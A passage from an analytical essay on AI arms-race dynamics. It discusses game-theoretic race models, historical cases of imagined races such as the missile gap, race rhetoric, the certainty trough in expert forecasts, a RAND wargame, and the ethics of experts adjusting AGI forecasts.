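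The example leaves out a lot. Governments can fund part of a programme, and they may want AI for reasons unrelated to a rival. The state that comes second may still benefit as the technology spreads. A programme can also raise q by making the capability arrive sooner, which makes the forecast partly self-fulfilling. In the United States, companies were already spending far more on AI than the government, so a public programme might have added little to the country's chance of being first. The example also treats the danger as fixed, although hurrying could increase it. Officials rarely write down any of these numbers.

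### How much safety do competitors give up?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that last problem. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80 per cent chance of working and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

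A team scores 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it scores 1 − e, where e measures enmity and ranges from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others are doing. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own choice.

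Capability varies at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A large μ means that skill matters more than taking risks. With μ set at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone's capability is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, e = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

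When teams know nothing about capabilities, the best safety level is μ/(en), capped at 1. For two hostile teams that is 2/2, or complete safety, and for five it is 2/5, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. A team that knows its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, also capped at 1. A leader therefore cuts precautions when a rival is close behind and can take all of them when its lead is large. This supports part of Amodei's 2026 argument, that an American lead left room for caution.

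Armstrong and colleagues concluded that a race can become more dangerous when teams know more about one another's ability. This result applies more directly to a published comparison of American and Chinese models than to a forecast that AGI will arrive by 2030. It also concerns teams that are already racing. With better information, a government that wrongly believes it has a close rival could decide not to enter the race. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that keeping capabilities secret makes it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

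Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, note that this earlier model omits the incentives to invest. In their own model, two countries choose between a baseline strategy and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. If the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk of hurrying, both tend to hurry. If the perceived risk is greater, they may still hurry, but cooperation becomes more stable. However, the model assumes it is certain that exactly one country will develop AGI, and that both have the same information. This sets q at 100 per cent and leaves out the question of feasibility, which has divided experts since the 1960s.

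Specialists in international security disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period when states cannot tell how close their rivals are. A faster and more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is the danger, because competitors are already cutting corners on safety and security. Kreps's proposal depends on openness, which competitors have little reason to offer. Brundage therefore has the stronger case unless someone finds a way to verify what each side has built.

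Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders act on their beliefs about AGI, whether or not those beliefs are true. If they think a rival will soon be able to destroy their nuclear forces, they might attack first, even if no machine could ever do that. A mistaken forecast could therefore help provoke an attack, which would do far more harm than a wasted research budget.

### Racing against rivals who had stopped

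During the Second World War, American scientists raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany did, but in June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), Hitler's armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the German physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too late to affect the war. Germany also needed the materials and workers elsewhere.

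The Manhattan Project produced the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, a little over three years after Hitler's decision, so the German estimate was about right. That estimate had helped to stop the German programme, while fear of the programme drove scientists in the United States to build the weapon.

Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, accepts that these scientists were right to press for a bomb given what they knew, but thinks they may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. Few reconsidered after learning that there was no German programme to deter. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who learned this in late 1944, was the only scientist to resign over it.

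A second mistaken race began in the late 1950s, when many American experts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, although the United States was never behind. In late 1957 the CIA projected that the Soviets would have 100 by 1960, and the Air Force projected 500. By the end of 1960 the Soviets had deployed two, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

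Much of this error arose because analysts estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, and politicians compared that number with what the United States was planning to build. The Defense Department did not introduce estimates of what the Soviets probably would do until January 1960. Inferring from China's chips and researchers that it is racing towards AGI is a similar mistake, because these show what the country could attempt, not what its government has decided to do.

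Other people had reasons to encourage the error. The Air Force stood to gain from a large Soviet threat, and John F. Kennedy used the supposed gap in his presidential campaign. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about his missile production and told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. The Arms Control Association says it is hard to be sure about the motives of the Air Force or the Democrats who used its figures, but Khrushchev's are much clearer.

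AI would be easier to exaggerate than missiles, which spy planes and satellites can photograph. Missy Cummings, an AI researcher quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that a country could fake an advance and lead others to waste money on something unachievable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) similarly notes that AI is difficult to count and that tests of its abilities are often imprecise. Two governments could therefore look at the same evidence and each conclude that the other was ahead.

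Governments have also made the opposite mistake. Americans expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in 1949. Readers of Belfield's article objected that he chose cases that suited his argument and judged them with hindsight. He answered that he meant them as a warning, not as an estimate of how often such mistakes happen. That is a fair defence, because two cases can show that brilliant people can misjudge a race, but not that most races are imaginary.

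Belfield's account of Soviet biological weapons offers less hope that a public statement can end a race. President Richard Nixon announced in 1969 that the United States would give up such weapons, and it did. The Soviet Union assumed that the Americans would cheat and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Correcting a mistaken belief about a rival may also come too late. The United States did not slow its missile programme when the supposed missile gap disappeared. By then a programme has staff, contractors and supporters who want it to continue.

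### When talk of a race changes policy

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the risks of an actual AI race from the risks of describing AI development as one. The description alone might encourage people to neglect safety or make conflict more likely. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes essays from a Cambridge University project, which warn that the description could become self-fulfilling even if it is inaccurate. In the funding example, this happens when B treats A's fear as evidence.

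That had not clearly happened among governments by late 2026. Despite several years of American talk about a race to AGI, Rendall and colleagues wrote in October that China did not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the same researchers, also concluded that no real AGI race was under way, although rhetoric had moved toward one. American beliefs had, however, affected China's spending on chips.

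Talk of a race can also affect policy and investment without appearing in any public budget, so a study that counted only government grants would miss these effects. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that American politicians and executives use such talk to resist regulation at home and to reduce international initiatives to statements of principle. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of Stargate, a $500 billion project that technology companies backed and President Trump endorsed, with the need to stay competitive as one justification.

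*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a harsher view, that the race between the United States and China began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. On this view, many of its promoters benefit through investment and looser rules, and the real race to AGI is between mostly American companies. The claim about companies is well supported, since they were competing hard and spending heavily. But calling the national race a fiction goes too far if it implies that China, which officially aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, was not competing at all.

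### Who is most certain?

When forecasts conflict, officials might reasonably trust the people closest to the technology, but those people are not always the most confident. In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) writes that the people who produce technical knowledge are often quite uncertain about it, because they know how many choices and approximations went into it. People who are committed to the technology but do not produce the knowledge themselves are the least uncertain, which is the trough in the title. Outsiders who distrust the technology or favour an alternative are the most uncertain. Collins and Pinch, in *The Golem at Large*, similarly observe that people with more direct experience of a case are often less sure who is right.

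If MacKenzie's pattern holds for AI, programme managers, investors and political advisers would be the most certain, and they also do much of the talking to ministers. Some historical cases fit this pattern. The researcher Yngve declined to give a date for machine translation, while the project director Macdonald gave one. Fuchi was more cautious about the Fifth Generation than his American admirers were.

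This pattern has exceptions. Herbert Simon wrote AI programs and was still far too confident. Leaders of AI companies in the 2020s were closer to the evidence than most of their critics, and their confidence served them fairly well. Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, found that producers and users of knowledge can be hard to separate, and that modellers were sometimes worse than users at seeing their models' faults. An official looking for the best forecaster will therefore learn more by asking what evidence each person has seen, and which part of the forecast depends on it, than by simply looking for the most cautious insider.

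### The "Two Moonshots" exercise

RAND has watched people make such judgements in simulated crises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots", in which participants advised a simulated president. They first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company asked for government support, saying it had passed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI.

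The participants included researchers, technologists, industry leaders and policymakers, according to Rich Girven of RAND. By late 2025 his team had run 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of participation. That is about thirteen people a session, so the six runs of "Two Moonshots" probably involved around eighty.

Participants realised they had to judge whether the technical claims were true. China's twelve-month schedule implied a claim about feasibility, and the American company was making one openly while asking for help. Participants wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself and to find out quickly whether reaching AGI first would give a lasting advantage. In the funding example's terms, they were unsure about both q and V.

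Their recommendations depended largely on V. Those who believed in a strong first-mover advantage favoured an aggressive response, even though it would bypass normal government procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hinder China's. Participants who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. How much time they thought they had depended on how they defined AGI, so people who heard the same reports could disagree about whether there was an emergency.

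The exercise is good evidence about the questions people raise under pressure, but weaker evidence about how a forecast affects a budget. Nobody was spending real money, and the scenario included an intelligence report of a Chinese race, so participants did not have to judge whether one existed. Predd and colleagues do not report a comparison group that received a different date. A future exercise could give some groups a twelve-month schedule and others a ten-year one, keep everything else the same, and compare how much each group would spend.

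### May experts adjust a forecast for its effect?

If forecasts can start races, an expert might be tempted to publish one to prevent a race. In the funding example, suppose a forecaster believes that q is 20 per cent but tells State A it is 14. A cancels its programme, B has nothing to react to, and the two states save $60 billion. If a race would also endanger millions of people, a small lie might seem justified. Telling a government that AI is far away can stop a programme more easily than telling it that AI is near and dangerous, so an expert who fears a race has a particular reason to understate progress.

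In a more moderate version of this argument, a forecaster thinks any figure from 10 to 20 per cent is defensible and has to choose what to emphasise. That choice may reasonably depend on which error would do more harm, just as an engineer assessing a bridge gives more weight to the chance of collapse than to the cost of extra steel. This is acceptable as long as the expert gives the whole range and explains the choice, but hiding the upper half of the range to produce a particular decision is deception.

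Experts can also stay silent. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years because he feared what others would do with it. Withholding a dangerous method leaves people ignorant without misleading them, but it is much less practical when dozens of companies and laboratories are working on the same problem.

Adjusted forecasts stop working once officials suspect them. Suppose A learns that some experts halve their estimates to discourage a race, so it starts doubling every estimate it receives. If an expert lowers 20 per cent to 10, A doubles it back to 20 and the adjustment has no effect. But A also doubles the estimate of an honest expert who believes the figure is 10 per cent. That puts it above the threshold, so A launches a programme it would not have launched had it taken the forecast at face value.

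The forecaster would also need to know things AI experts usually do not, such as a government's threshold, its view of its rival and what its intelligence agencies have already reported. A forecast that discourages one state might encourage another to try to overtake it. This uncertainty makes the case for deception weak, even for someone who cares only about consequences. The case is strongest for a forecaster who is certain of the political effect, but nothing in the nine cases suggests that anyone could have been certain of it.

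Forecasters can reduce the risk of misunderstanding by separating three claims: that a capability could exist by 2030, that a rival is trying to build it, and that whoever builds it first will dominate. Participants in a 2025 meeting reported by the Federation of American Scientists recommended defining advanced AI by what it could do, such as automating much of research and development or working alone for long periods. They also cautioned against treating competition with China as a simple, symmetrical race. This approach lets a government prepare for a capability that may arrive soon without assuming that it must be the first to build it.

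The historical record contains much open advocacy but little proof that experts published forecasts they did not believe. Feigenbaum and McCorduck, Lighthill and Amodei all wanted particular results, and some perhaps stood to gain, but they could still have believed their forecasts. To prove deception, a historian would need something like a letter or diary in which the expert privately gave a different estimate.

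The closest example is the colleagues who privately agreed with Parnas about missile-defence software but still wanted the research money. If his account is accurate, they let the government keep believing something they thought was false because the belief was useful to them. They could do this by leaving the public argument to Parnas, without publishing a false forecast themselves.
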